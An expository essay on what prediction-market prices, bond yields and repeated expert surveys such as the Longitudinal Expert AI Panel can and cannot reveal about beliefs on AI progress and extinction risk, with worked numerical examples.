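Suppose a worried trader gives some event a 20% chance this year and a sceptic gives it 1%. Each has $100 and logarithmic utility, so each bets to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, which gamblers call Kelly betting. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) gives the rule for how much to stake. At a price of m, a trader whose probability p is higher than m spends a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of their wealth on the event, and one whose p is lower spends (m − p)/m against it. The two sides balance when the price equals the average belief weighted by wealth, which is 10.5% in this example.

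At this price the worried trader spends $10.61 on about 101 contracts, and the sceptic spends $90.48 to take the other side at 89.5 cents per contract. Neither then wants to trade further. They also have no reason to reconsider their beliefs, because in this model they treat the price as the terms of a bet and not as information.

Once the year is over, the winner has more money and therefore more influence on the price of the next contract. If the next question is identical, the price changes even though neither trader's belief has:

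| Outcome | Worried trader's wealth | Sceptic's wealth | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any outcome | $100 | $100 | 10.5% |
| The event doesn't happen | $89.39 | $110.61 | 9.5% |
| The event happens | $190.48 | $9.52 | 19.1% |
| Ten years in a row without the event | $21.23 | $178.77 | 3.0% |

Someone who followed only the price would think that opinion had moved a point towards the sceptic's view after one quiet year and had nearly reached it after ten.

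The price still moves for a good reason. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that wealth shifts between Kelly bettors exactly as Bayes' rule would shift the beliefs of an observer who initially gave each of these two traders an even chance of being right. Over a series of questions, the market's total log loss can exceed the best trader's by at most ln(1/w), where w is that trader's initial share of the wealth. If two traders start with equal wealth, the limit is 0.69, however many questions there are. The price can therefore come to give more weight to the more accurate trader even if neither trader changes their beliefs. But this takes many resolved questions, and extinction by 2100 is a single question. Until it resolves, the weights in its price depend on money that traders made outside that question.

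Many gamblers stake only a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to staking the full amount with a belief that has moved part of the way to the market price. Suppose two equally wealthy traders put the probability of an event at 20% and 1%, and the price is 10.5%. If both halve their Kelly stakes, they bet as if they believed 15.25% and 5.75%. The price stays the same, so it can't show whether seeing it has brought their beliefs closer together. The number of contracts falls by half, but that could also mean that both traders have become more cautious. If only the sceptic halves their stake, the price rises to 13.7%.

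### Why rational traders might refuse to bet

An offer to bet is evidence about what the person making it knows. Milgrom and Stokey (1982) used this in *Information, trade and common knowledge* to prove that, under certain conditions, private information never gives rational people a reason to trade.

In their example, Alice and Bob consider an even one-dollar bet, with Alice betting that an event will happen and Bob that it won't. There are five possible pieces of evidence, which make the event 80%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 20% likely. Alice can't tell the first piece from the second or the third from the fourth. Bob can't tell the second from the third or the fourth from the fifth. The third is the true one. Alice thinks the event is two-thirds likely to happen, Bob thinks it is two-thirds likely not to, and so both like the bet.

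If they think further, they no longer have a reason to bet. Bob would refuse if he saw the first piece of evidence. So if Alice knows it is the first or second and Bob accepts, it must be the second. That is bad for her, so she should refuse. Alice would refuse if she saw the fifth piece, so by the same reasoning Bob should refuse whenever he knows it is the fourth or fifth. Both would accept only if the evidence were the third piece, which makes the event 50% likely. Anyone who dislikes risk even slightly would then turn the bet down.

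The theorem assumes that traders don't like risk for its own sake, and that earlier trading has left no exchange that would benefit them all. It also assumes common knowledge that the new trade is feasible and acceptable to everyone. The traders' beliefs must also be "concordant", meaning that they agree on how likely each piece of evidence would be if the event were coming and if it weren't. They can still disagree about how likely the event is, so this requirement is weaker than Aumann's common prior.

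The theorem therefore allows the first trade between someone at 20% and someone at 1%, who bet because their priors differ, but it rules out a second trade prompted by private news. Suppose the worried trader privately learns something after the first trade that is three times as likely if the event is coming as if it is not. She would like to buy more at 10.5 cents, but the sceptic can guess why and won't sell at that price. Milgrom and Stokey prove that there is an equilibrium in which the price reveals all the private information. The price of a contract on the event triples relative to the price of one against it, rising from 10.5 to 26 cents without a trade. The worried trader is now at 42.9% and the sceptic at 2.9%, so the odds ratio between them is still about 25.

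In this equilibrium, the change in price depends only on the strength of the evidence, while the price itself also depends on the traders' priors and wealth. Both traders can learn from a jump to 26 cents even if neither learned anything from the price of 10.5 cents. Price changes are therefore a better guide than price levels to what others have found out, provided that traders interpret evidence in the same way.

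Traders often disagree about what evidence on AI risk means. If one trader finds a successful safety test reassuring and another finds it alarming, their beliefs are not concordant, and the change in price does not measure an agreed strength of evidence. Milgrom and Stokey show that even a public announcement can then lead to new trading. Heavy trading after news about AI may therefore be a sign that people disagree about what the news means, although some of them may just enjoy betting.

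### How much a price reveals about beliefs

In the two-trader example, the price equals the average belief because the traders have logarithmic utility. Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, considered risk-neutral traders who stake their whole budget whenever the price differs from their belief. At a price of 10.5 cents, a dollar buys 9.5 contracts on the event but only 1.1 against it, so the two sides balance only if 10.5% of the money is on the event. If budgets are unrelated to beliefs, 10.5% of the traders put the event's probability above the price, and almost 90% put it below.

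The average belief could then be anywhere between π² and 2π − π², where π is the price. For a price of 10.5 cents, the range is 1.1% to 19.9%. At the low end, the buyers put the probability just above 10.5% and everyone else puts it at zero. At the high end, the buyers are certain the event will happen and everyone else puts the probability just below 10.5%. The price does not show how widely beliefs are spread, and it stays the same if every trader's belief moves part of the way towards it.

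The interval is narrow in percentage points when the price is near 0 or 1, so Manski considers such prices very informative about the average. For small probabilities, however, the ratio of the interval's top to its bottom grows as the price falls, from 3 at 50 cents to 18 at 10.5 cents and 199 at one cent. Someone trying to tell a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk would learn very little from such a low price.

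Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that risk-neutral traders are an extreme case. They found that when traders had more usual attitudes to risk and their beliefs were spread over about ten percentage points, the price was typically within one percentage point of the average belief. On the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, and about 62% of people in polls thought he was the likelier winner. Wolfers and Zitzewitz tried several attitudes to risk and several distributions of beliefs that fit both facts, and the average belief was always close to 55%.

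Wolfers and Zitzewitz offer a good defence of election markets, but it is weakest for questions like AI risk. They find that the gap between price and average belief grows as beliefs spread out, depends most on the assumptions when beliefs are close to 0 or 1, and may not be small if beliefs form two clusters. Forecasts of extinction from AI have all three features. If the aim is to learn what people believe, Manski's alternative of asking them for probabilities and rewarding them with a proper scoring rule seems better, and it also shows how far apart they are.

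### Community medians and comparisons between platforms

Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, collects probabilities from its users and publishes a community median. Money doesn't affect how much a forecast counts. Suppose nine people say an event has a 1% chance and one says 20%, so the median is 1%. If the same ten people trade in a prediction market and have logarithmic utility and equal wealth, the price is 2.9%. If the person who said 20% has half the money, the price is 10.5%. So the number on Metaculus can differ from the price on a market such as Polymarket or Kalshi even if both have the same users with the same beliefs.

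Metaculus has usually hidden the community median for a while after a question opens, so that the first forecasters have to think for themselves. It also gives recent forecasts more weight than old ones. This keeps the median from lagging behind the news, but the median can then move when nobody has changed their mind. For example, suppose five old forecasts stand at 0.1%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 20%, and a fresh forecast counts twice as much as an old one. If the two most worried forecasters enter the same numbers again, the median rises from 1% to 10%.

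Some people in Delphi studies conformed to the group median after seeing it. A forecasting platform could test whether its users do the same by keeping the median hidden from a random half of the people who open each question. Hiding it from everyone at first and then comparing early forecasts with late ones doesn't test this, because news also arrives in between.

Forecasts on one platform can also affect those on another. On real-money markets, arbitrage pushes prices together. If a contract costs 12 cents on one platform and the opposite contract costs 85 cents on another, a trader who buys both pays 97 cents, before fees, for a guaranteed dollar. Traders can do this without any opinion about AI, so matching prices are not two independent estimates. Metaculus users can't make this trade, but they can look up a market price before they forecast.

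The arbitrage works only if both contracts resolve by the same rules, and wording matters a great deal for AI. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) classified AI model releases as good or bad news about the pace of AI progress by whether Metaculus's median date for general AI moved earlier or later around each release. But on other questions, such as whether human-level AI would exist before 2040, even the "bad" releases seemed to be good news on average, though less so than the "good" ones, so someone who followed a single question could have got the direction wrong.

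Different deadlines can also make forecasts appear to disagree. At a constant yearly risk, a 20% chance of catastrophe between 2026 and 2100 implies only about a 1.2% chance by 2030, so a 2030 contract priced at one cent and a 20% forecast for 2100 may reflect nearly the same view. But differences in wording can explain only some gaps. A question that covers more kinds of catastrophe, or allows more time for the same one, should never have a lower probability than the narrower question. If it does, either the two groups of forecasters disagree or the numbers measure something other than belief.

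### Why nobody can collect on extinction

A contract that pays a dollar if humanity goes extinct is worthless to its owner, however likely extinction is, because nobody would be alive to pay the dollar or spend it. A trader who puts the chance of extinction at 20% would not pay even one cent for it. *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with*, a LessWrong post written when contracts for 2025 were trading, suggests this is a large part of why Polymarket and Kalshi had no markets on human extinction by a given date. Everyone could bet against extinction without ever having to face a loss.

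Financial markets in general have the same problem as prediction markets. Overcoming Bias' *Speculators Foresee No Catastrophe* notes that speculators wouldn't price in the risk of extinction, because extinction would destroy all assets and investors. Play money doesn't solve this, since a good reputation is no use after extinction. A forecaster who cares only about their eventual score should put the probability of extinction at 0%, because that gives the best score in every future where someone is left to compute it.

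A long deadline creates the opposite error. If someone overpays by offering 10 cents for a contract on extinction by 2100, a seller has to lock up the other 90 cents for 74 years to earn those 10. Unless the platform pays interest, the return is about 0.14% a year. Few people would bother, so a price that is far too high could last for decades.

### Proxies, conditional markets and loans

One way round the problem is to trade contracts on earlier events that people would survive, such as a dangerous capability appearing in an AI system. These contracts can pay out, but the payout problem still affects their price. *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* shows that a trader should value a contract on event E at

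P(E) × (1 − P(X|E)) / (1 − P(X)),

where X is extinction before the contract pays. This is the probability of E given that humanity survives until then. Suppose the capability has a 30% chance of appearing, and the chance of extinction before the payout is 20% if it appears and 2% if it doesn't. The contract is then worth 25.9 cents instead of 30. The warning sign looks less likely precisely because it is dangerous.

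The effect is small for short contracts. The post's example is a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which could delay advanced AI by stopping chip production. If the chance of extinction that year is 3%, or 0.2% with an invasion, a contract on an invasion that would otherwise cost 9 cents should cost 9.27 cents. Extinction after the payout date doesn't affect the price. The larger weakness of proxies is that someone still has to translate their prices into a risk of extinction. Participants in the 2023 collaboration found few events by 2030 that would change their minds much.

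In a conditional market, traders bet on one event on the condition that another happens, and get their money back if the condition isn't met. For example, traders in one market could bet on whether a catastrophe will kill a tenth of humanity, on the condition that the US passes an AI safety law. Traders in a second market could bet on the same catastrophe on the condition that the US doesn't pass the law. Comparing the two prices seems to show whether the law would help.

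But the law may pass mainly in worlds that are already dangerous. Suppose a calm world with a 2% risk and a racing world with a 20% risk are equally likely, and the law would halve the risk in either. It has a 10% chance of passing in the calm world and a 60% chance in the racing one. Traders who understood this would price the catastrophe at 8.7% with the law and 7.5% without it. Those prices would be correct, but a legislator who took the difference between them as the law's effect would reject a law that halves the risk. *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* raises a similar doubt about contracts on AI safety bills, since a bill may be a sign of careful government or of fear in a race. And if the outcome being priced is extinction, a conditional contract is as worthless as an ordinary one.

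Robin Hanson has suggested betting on disasters with tickets to refuges, shelters where some people might survive. People who expect a disaster should pay more for a ticket, which they can use when the disaster comes. *Futarchy, xrisks and near misses* objects that a rational bettor on such risks still makes money only if the disaster happens. Someone who correctly sees a 20% risk will lose four times out of five, and a civilisation doesn't get enough disasters to show that they were right.

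A loan reverses the order of payment, so the worried person receives money now, while it is still useful, and repays it with extra interest if the world survives. Someone who gives extinction a 20% chance by 2100 sees an 80% chance of having to repay, so they should accept a repayment 25% larger than on an ordinary loan. Spread over 74 years, this adds only 0.3 percentage points of interest a year. For a sceptic who puts the chance at 1%, it adds 0.01 points.

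Their whole disagreement is therefore worth about 0.3 percentage points of interest a year, which a lender's doubts about repayment could easily outweigh. Those doubts would be reasonable, because a borrower who expects the world to end has less reason to save, and both parties will probably be dead by 2100. The scheme works better for people who expect extinction soon, since a 20% chance within ten years would justify about 2.2 extra percentage points a year.

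### Reading AI risk from interest rates

The bond market is, in effect, a very large market in such loans. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that investors who expected transformative AI would save less, whether they expected it to make them rich or to kill them. Lenders would then demand higher real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. In a standard textbook model, the real rate is roughly

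r = ρ + δ + γg,

where ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people as they get richer.

Chow and colleagues checked the link with growth using inflation-linked bonds and surveys of expected inflation from 89 countries. They found that higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real rates. In the forum post that first made the argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They thought this could mean either that transformative AI was unlikely in that period or that markets were radically underestimating how soon it would come.

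Interest rates are a better test for an expected boom than for a moderate perceived risk of extinction. Chow and colleagues define the boom as world output growing by more than 30% a year. If γ is 2, investors who were sure of it would push rates up by tens of percentage points. A 20% chance of extinction by 2100, spread evenly over the years, would add only 0.3 points, as in the loan example, and a rise of 0.15 points in expected yearly growth would add the same amount. Low rates are therefore evidence that investors don't expect an imminent boom, but they hardly show whether investors see a moderate risk of extinction.

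Comparing the prices of two assets can't isolate the risk of extinction either. Andrews and Farboodi show that the ratio of the prices of two assets that pay out at the same date depends only on futures in which money still has value. If the chance of extinction before that date rises from zero to 10% and nothing else changes, both prices fall by 10% and their ratio stays the same. Only the overall level of interest rates can reflect the risk, and many other things affect that level.

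Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models households that expect their share of future AI labour to depend on their wealth when the technology arrives. In the model, competition for those shares raises interest rates substantially before the technology exists, so high rates would not have to mean that investors expected to die or expected everyone to become rich. Conversely, Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that an expected boom need not raise rates, because "economic growth" is not really one thing.

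Bond prices have moved in the opposite direction to what Chow and colleagues' argument would suggest. Andrews and Farboodi looked at 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around these dates, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus's forecast date for general AI moved earlier.

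In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release corresponds to a fall of 0.049 percentage points in expected yearly growth, or of 0.098 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, which could be either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. Investors may therefore have become less worried about extinction, less hopeful about abundance or less optimistic about growth. They may also have changed their minds about none of these. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations, for instance that AI shifts income to rich households that save more, or that it improves the government's finances and so makes its bonds safer. They can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

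An investor who was sure that the bond market underestimated the risk would also struggle to correct its prices. She could bet on higher interest rates, but she would profit only if other investors came to share her fear while there was still time to spend the money. They might not do so even if she were right about AI.

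## Expert surveys that publish their results

Surveys ask people directly for their probabilities, so there is no need to infer them from a market price. Organisers who repeat a survey and publish the results each time also disclose the group's forecast, but slowly. Respondents may read the last aggregate months or years before they answer again, or never read it.

The main example is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The Forecasting Research Institute started it in June 2025 and asks the same people new questions about once a month. Between the first and eighth surveys, its experts and superforecasters moved closer together, on average, on how much AI will change society. But AI companies released new models in the same months, and the published figures can't show how much of the movement came from reading other people's forecasts.

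### A standing panel

Karger and colleagues describe the panel's first three surveys, which they call waves. The panel included 339 experts: 119 who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the US public also took part. The institute wanted experts policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited researchers and staff at leading AI companies. About 7% of the roughly 4,000 people on its lists completed a survey.

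People with ties to effective altruism made up 28% of the experts who answered but 14% of those the institute had set out to reach. For employees of leading AI labs, the shares were 8% and 18%. Karger and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for both differences, and the results hardly changed. The weighted results would still be off if, for example, the economists who answered were more interested in AI than those who didn't.

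Each wave has five or six questions. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster spent 90. Experts receive about $167 per survey and superforecasters about $83. The institute also awards prizes for accurate forecasts, judged by proper scoring rules, and for well-argued explanations. These prizes give panelists some reason to use what they can learn from other people's forecasts.

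Panelists answer each survey alone, without teams or discussion. Karger and colleagues chose this design partly because debate had generally failed to resolve disagreements in the 2022 tournament. The survey gives panelists background information and past data on each question. Once the institute publishes the results, panelists can compare their own forecasts with everyone else's. The charts show the 10th to 90th percentiles of forecasts, and the reports summarise the arguments behind high and low answers.

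Panelists can't revise a forecast they have just given and must wait until the institute asks the same question again. The first paper came out on 10 November 2025, so panelists had more than five months to read the results of Wave 1 before Wave 8 opened in April 2026.

The written explanations give some idea of how panelists respond to other people's forecasts. One question asked for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems, and people had solved one of them by July 2025. Experts with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one. Most experts with low forecasts either didn't mention this or dismissed it as company talk. One instead cited the president of the institute that awards the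 prize, who had said that AI was very far from contributing anything serious.

Hassabis may have changed some minds, or people who already expected success may have quoted whoever agreed with them. Either way, the experts still disagreed widely after his public forecast. A quarter of them put the chance above 81% and another quarter put it below about 30%, an odds ratio of roughly 10. That is slightly more than the ratio between the two groups' final medians in the 2022 tournament.

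### The same question nine months later

In Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute repeated a Wave 1 question about how AI's effect on society by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies. The question uses a scale invented by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7 (a "technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 (a technology of the century), agriculture at level 9, and the rise of humans at level 10. Panelists divide 100% probability among the levels, and the institute calculates each person's expected level.

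The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the average for people who answered both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters:

| Average expected level | Wave 1 | Wave 8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 levels to 0.17. The gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81, although all three groups could read the same published results.

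Individual forecasts changed much more than the averages did. About 15% of the experts and superforecasters (roughly 40 people) raised their expected level by more than one, and 11% (roughly 29 people) lowered it by more than one. Most of these large changes cancelled out, leaving a net rise. Some of the changes were probably noise, because few people would divide 100% among six levels the same way nine months later.

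The institute's summary gives no standard deviation or interquartile range for either wave, so it doesn't show whether individuals' forecasts moved closer together. The nearest thing to a measure of spread is which level each person considered most likely. Among experts who answered both waves, the share choosing "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters' most common choice changed from "technology of the decade" in Wave 1 (38%) to "technology of the century" in Wave 8 (43%).

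More experts can choose the same level even when their estimates stay as far apart as before, so an increase doesn't necessarily mean that their views are converging. Suppose five experts expect levels of 7.4, 7.4, 7.6, 8.2 and 9.0, and each chooses the nearest whole number as the most likely level. Two of them choose level 8. If all five raise their estimates by 0.2, four choose level 8, but they disagree as much as before.

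### What else happened in those nine months

The experts' average expected level rose by 0.2 and the superforecasters' by 0.4. This would have happened if news about AI had raised everyone's expected level in both groups by 0.3, and each group had also moved about a quarter of the way towards the other's old average. People in laboratory studies usually give advice a similar weight. This fit alone may not be enough to show that publishing the results worked.

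The figures fit just as well if nobody read the results and the superforecasters reacted twice as strongly to the news. They had started lower, so the same news may have surprised them more. Two groups surveyed in two waves give only two changes to explain, and many combinations of news and disclosure explain both perfectly. Disclosure alone is the only explanation that clearly fails, because experts who learned that superforecasters and the public expected less should have lowered their forecasts, but they raised them.

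The public's average doesn't settle the question either. It should have risen by more than 0.07 if people had followed the same news or the experts' published forecasts, but perhaps they followed neither.

In Wave 4, which closed on 20 December 2025, panelists forecast the best score that AI would reach on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 33% by the time the results came out. One reader replied that this meant solving 5 of 15 problems, and that earlier models had together already solved 3. Even so, an expert who had not expected that score until 2030 had good reason to revise other forecasts too, whatever the rest of the panel thought.

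Even forecasts within one wave don't all rest on the same information, because news can arrive while the survey is open. In Wave 8, panelists forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time the task takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. By then, more than 80% of the rise that the median expert expected by the end of the year had already happened. The result was available to panelists who answered on 10 May but not to those who answered in April.

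Asking the same people again keeps newcomers from changing the result, but dropout can still change it. The number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, and by 4% between the second and third. The comparison of Wave 1 with Wave 8 covers only people who stayed, who may follow AI more closely than those who left.

### Nearly the same median

Wave 8 also asked about AGI, which the institute defined as a commercially available system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile of every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If the panelists did agree, the median expert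 expected this to happen in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

People who quote the year 2050 often leave out the 80%. An expert who held exactly these median views would see only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 50% chance by the late 2050s. The medians for experts' own ranges also show wide uncertainty, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065.

The two groups are therefore only three years apart, while the typical expert's own range, from the lower quartile to the upper, covers 26 years. Such agreement is common on the panel. In the first three waves, Karger and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between experts and superforecasters in 69% of the forecasts where a higher or lower number clearly meant more AI progress. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists also gave similar answers. Of 408 pairwise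 comparisons between these professions, 32 (7.8%) showed a significant difference, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

Economists and computer scientists have similar medians, but experts within each group disagree a great deal. The middle half of experts' forecasts ranged from 9% to 30% for the share of US work hours that generative AI would assist in 2030, and from 10% to 50% for the share of new drug sales in 2040 that would come from drugs discovered by AI. Comparing only the two professions' medians misses most of the dispute about AI, which is within each profession.

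### Disagreement and uncertainty

To compare how much experts disagree with how unsure each of them is, Karger and colleagues split the variation in their forecasts into two parts. On most questions, experts gave a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles of what they expected. The researchers fitted a probability distribution to each person's answers and pooled these distributions, as if they picked an expert at random and then picked an outcome from that expert's distribution. If expert i's distribution has mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², then

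total variance = average of the σᵢ² + variance of the μᵢ.

The first term is uncertainty within experts and the second is disagreement between them. Suppose one expert expects 10% of work hours to involve AI and another expects 30%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. Uncertainty within experts and disagreement between them each contribute 100 to the variance, half the total.

Across all the questions that allowed forecasts as ranges, Karger and colleagues attribute 51% of the variation to disagreement between experts and 49% to uncertainty within experts. Disagreement accounted for 35% of the variation in forecasts of AI-assisted work hours in 2025, but 59% for sales of AI-discovered drugs in 2030. Among the public, disagreement accounted for 63% of the variation overall and uncertainty within individuals for 37%. The split also depends on the shape of the fitted distributions,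 because three percentiles give little information about what an expert thinks of extreme outcomes.

If the AGI question resembles the average one, experts' central estimates are spread about as widely as the typical expert's own range, and the middle half of those estimates would span roughly 26 years. This is only a rough guess, but it shows that the three-year gap between the group medians is a poor guide to individuals' estimates.

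But the 51% would be a poor measure of convergence. Suppose the two experts at 10% and 30% read each other's forecasts and move to 15% and 25%. The variance from disagreement falls from 100 to 25. If they also become more confident, so that each one's standard deviation drops from 10 points to 5, the variance from uncertainty also falls from 100 to 25. Disagreement still accounts for half of the total variance, although the gap between their forecasts has halved. Students in Jan Lorenz's experiment did become more confident after seeing other people's estimates.

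The method can also hide disagreement about small probabilities. The same formula works for an event that either happens or doesn't, where a forecaster at probability p has a variance of p(1 − p). For two forecasters at 25% and 0.1%, disagreement makes up only 14% of the total variance, even though one estimate is 250 times the other. Almost all the rest comes from the first forecaster's uncertainty about whether the event will happen. Applied to extinction, this method would suggest that the two camps mostly agreed, so for such risks it is better to report the forecasts themselves or the gap in log odds.

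### A vote reported as a probability

Some of the panel's questions have no outside source to settle them, so the institute settles them by asking the panel. Wave 1 described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress. In the rapid one, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The survey asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario.

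The first version of the paper by Karger and colleagues reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Readers pointed out that experts had predicted a share of votes, not a probability. A candidate polling at 55% of the vote, for example, may well be almost certain to win.

Suppose one panelist is sure that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario and that most will choose another. A second panelist sees a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone will choose the rapid scenario, and otherwise expects no one to choose it. Their answers would be the same because both expect an average share of 23%, but the first sees no chance that the rapid scenario will win the vote, while the second sees a 23% chance. The institute accepted the criticism and changed the text to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

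The mistake matters for disclosure because anyone who had read the first version, including panelists, could have revised their views based on a probability that no expert had given. The AGI question in Wave 8 avoids this mistake by asking for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree. But the answer still depends on how panelists expect one another to judge. Someone who is 95% sure that AGI will exist by 2100 might say 85% because she thinks a majority might not call it AGI.

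### Different respondents each time

The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from the research group AI Impacts, which usually asks a new set of people each time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date for human-level AI was 2061 in a survey published in 2018 and 2047 in the 2023 survey. The panel's superforecasters also gave 2047, but the match is a coincidence, because the two surveys define the goal differently and the panel's date applies only if AGI arrives before 2100.

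The median forecast can shift by decades between surveys without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 60% of respondents to one survey say 2070 and 40% say 2040, so the median is 2070. If 60% of respondents to the next survey come from the second group, the median becomes 2040. This could happen because researchers who expect rapid progress have become more common in the field, or more willing to answer surveys about it. Real changes of mind could produce the same result, and we can't tell which happened by comparing the two medians. Karger and colleagues mention two papers from 2022 that partly solved this problem by matching respondents to their answers from the earlier survey.

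Any pull that a published median had on later respondents in these surveys must have been weaker than other influences. The 2061 result was public for years, but the later survey's median was 2047. The 2023 survey's median of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment was also public, but the median in the round published in September 2026 was 10%, according to Portfolio. Publication did not visibly narrow the disagreement either, since the standard deviation of the extinction forecasts was slightly higher in 2023 than in 2022.

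These surveys also gave respondents less reason to look anything up. Karger and colleagues point out that respondents were paid for taking part, regardless of how accurate their answers were. A researcher could therefore express hope or alarm without being paid less.

### Reading an argument

If experts ignore each other's numbers because they have never heard the arguments behind them, a survey that supplied those arguments should change their minds. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, included a small test of this. It found that experts' beliefs fell into two clusters, one treating AI as a tool that people can control and the other treating it as an agent that people may be unable to control. Experts more familiar with the safety literature tended to hold the second view. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight",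 meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than people, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

The link was weak for the belief closest to a risk estimate, that catastrophic risks are overstated. This belief had a correlation of −0.23 with knowing about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Part of that correlation may come from the safety researchers, who made up about 9% of respondents and most of whom Field had recruited through an AI safety fellowship. They knew the terms and were much more worried than the others, and even a group this small can produce a good part of such a correlation.

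Field then randomly gave each participant one of four short readings. Three warned about AI or other powerful technologies: an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an essay by the technologist Bill Joy, and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but the readings had no statistically significant effect.

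Only 87 people got past this part of the survey, about 22 for each reading, so the test could have missed a modest effect. Field suggests that sceptics may not know the safety literature, and also that people hold coherent worldviews which they resist changing. The test provides some support for the second idea, but a few minutes with one text is too little time to learn the subject.

A public audience responded more in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), which surveyed people at a book talk at Harvard University in March 2026. Nate Soares argued, as he had in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superhuman AI would cause human extinction. Greg Kestin then questioned him, partly with counterarguments collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions. The event took about an hour. Attendees chose one of seven ranges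 to estimate the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded.

Of the 89 people who answered before and after, 29 moved to a higher range, 6 to a lower one, and 54 stayed where they were. The median range went from 40–60% to 60–80%, while the mean, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The changes depended on how much people said they had already heard about the subject:

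| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One person had heard nothing before.) This is roughly what one would expect if people respond to arguments that are new to them. It would also help explain why the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration barely moved, since many of them had already considered the arguments. The result for experts depends on two people and could easily be chance.

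The event also created a difference between groups. Beforehand, familiarity had no significant relationship with people's estimates, but afterwards newcomers gave higher estimates than experts. People who hear the same talk can end up further apart if it is new to only some of them.

The study has no comparison group, and one of its two authors gave the talk. The talk had an alarming title, and the audience had chosen to attend. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees may have felt pressure to report more worry afterwards. Attendees rated their earlier familiarity only after the talk, which may have changed how much they thought they had known.

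More importantly for disclosure, the audience heard arguments, mostly from one side, so the study did not measure how people respond to a group's forecast. A forecast could have had the opposite effect. For example, an attendee whose estimate was 50% would have lowered it to 29% after learning that the median AI researcher in 2023 had said 5%, if they gave that figure the usual weight of 0.3 in log odds.

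### Testing disclosure on the panel

The standing panel would be a good place to test this directly. Karger and colleagues have already tried different default answers in the software panelists use to enter forecasts. When a question is repeated, the software could show the last published median to a random half of the panel, which would separate the median's effect from that of new models. The test would probably underestimate the effect, because some people in the other half would already have read the published results.

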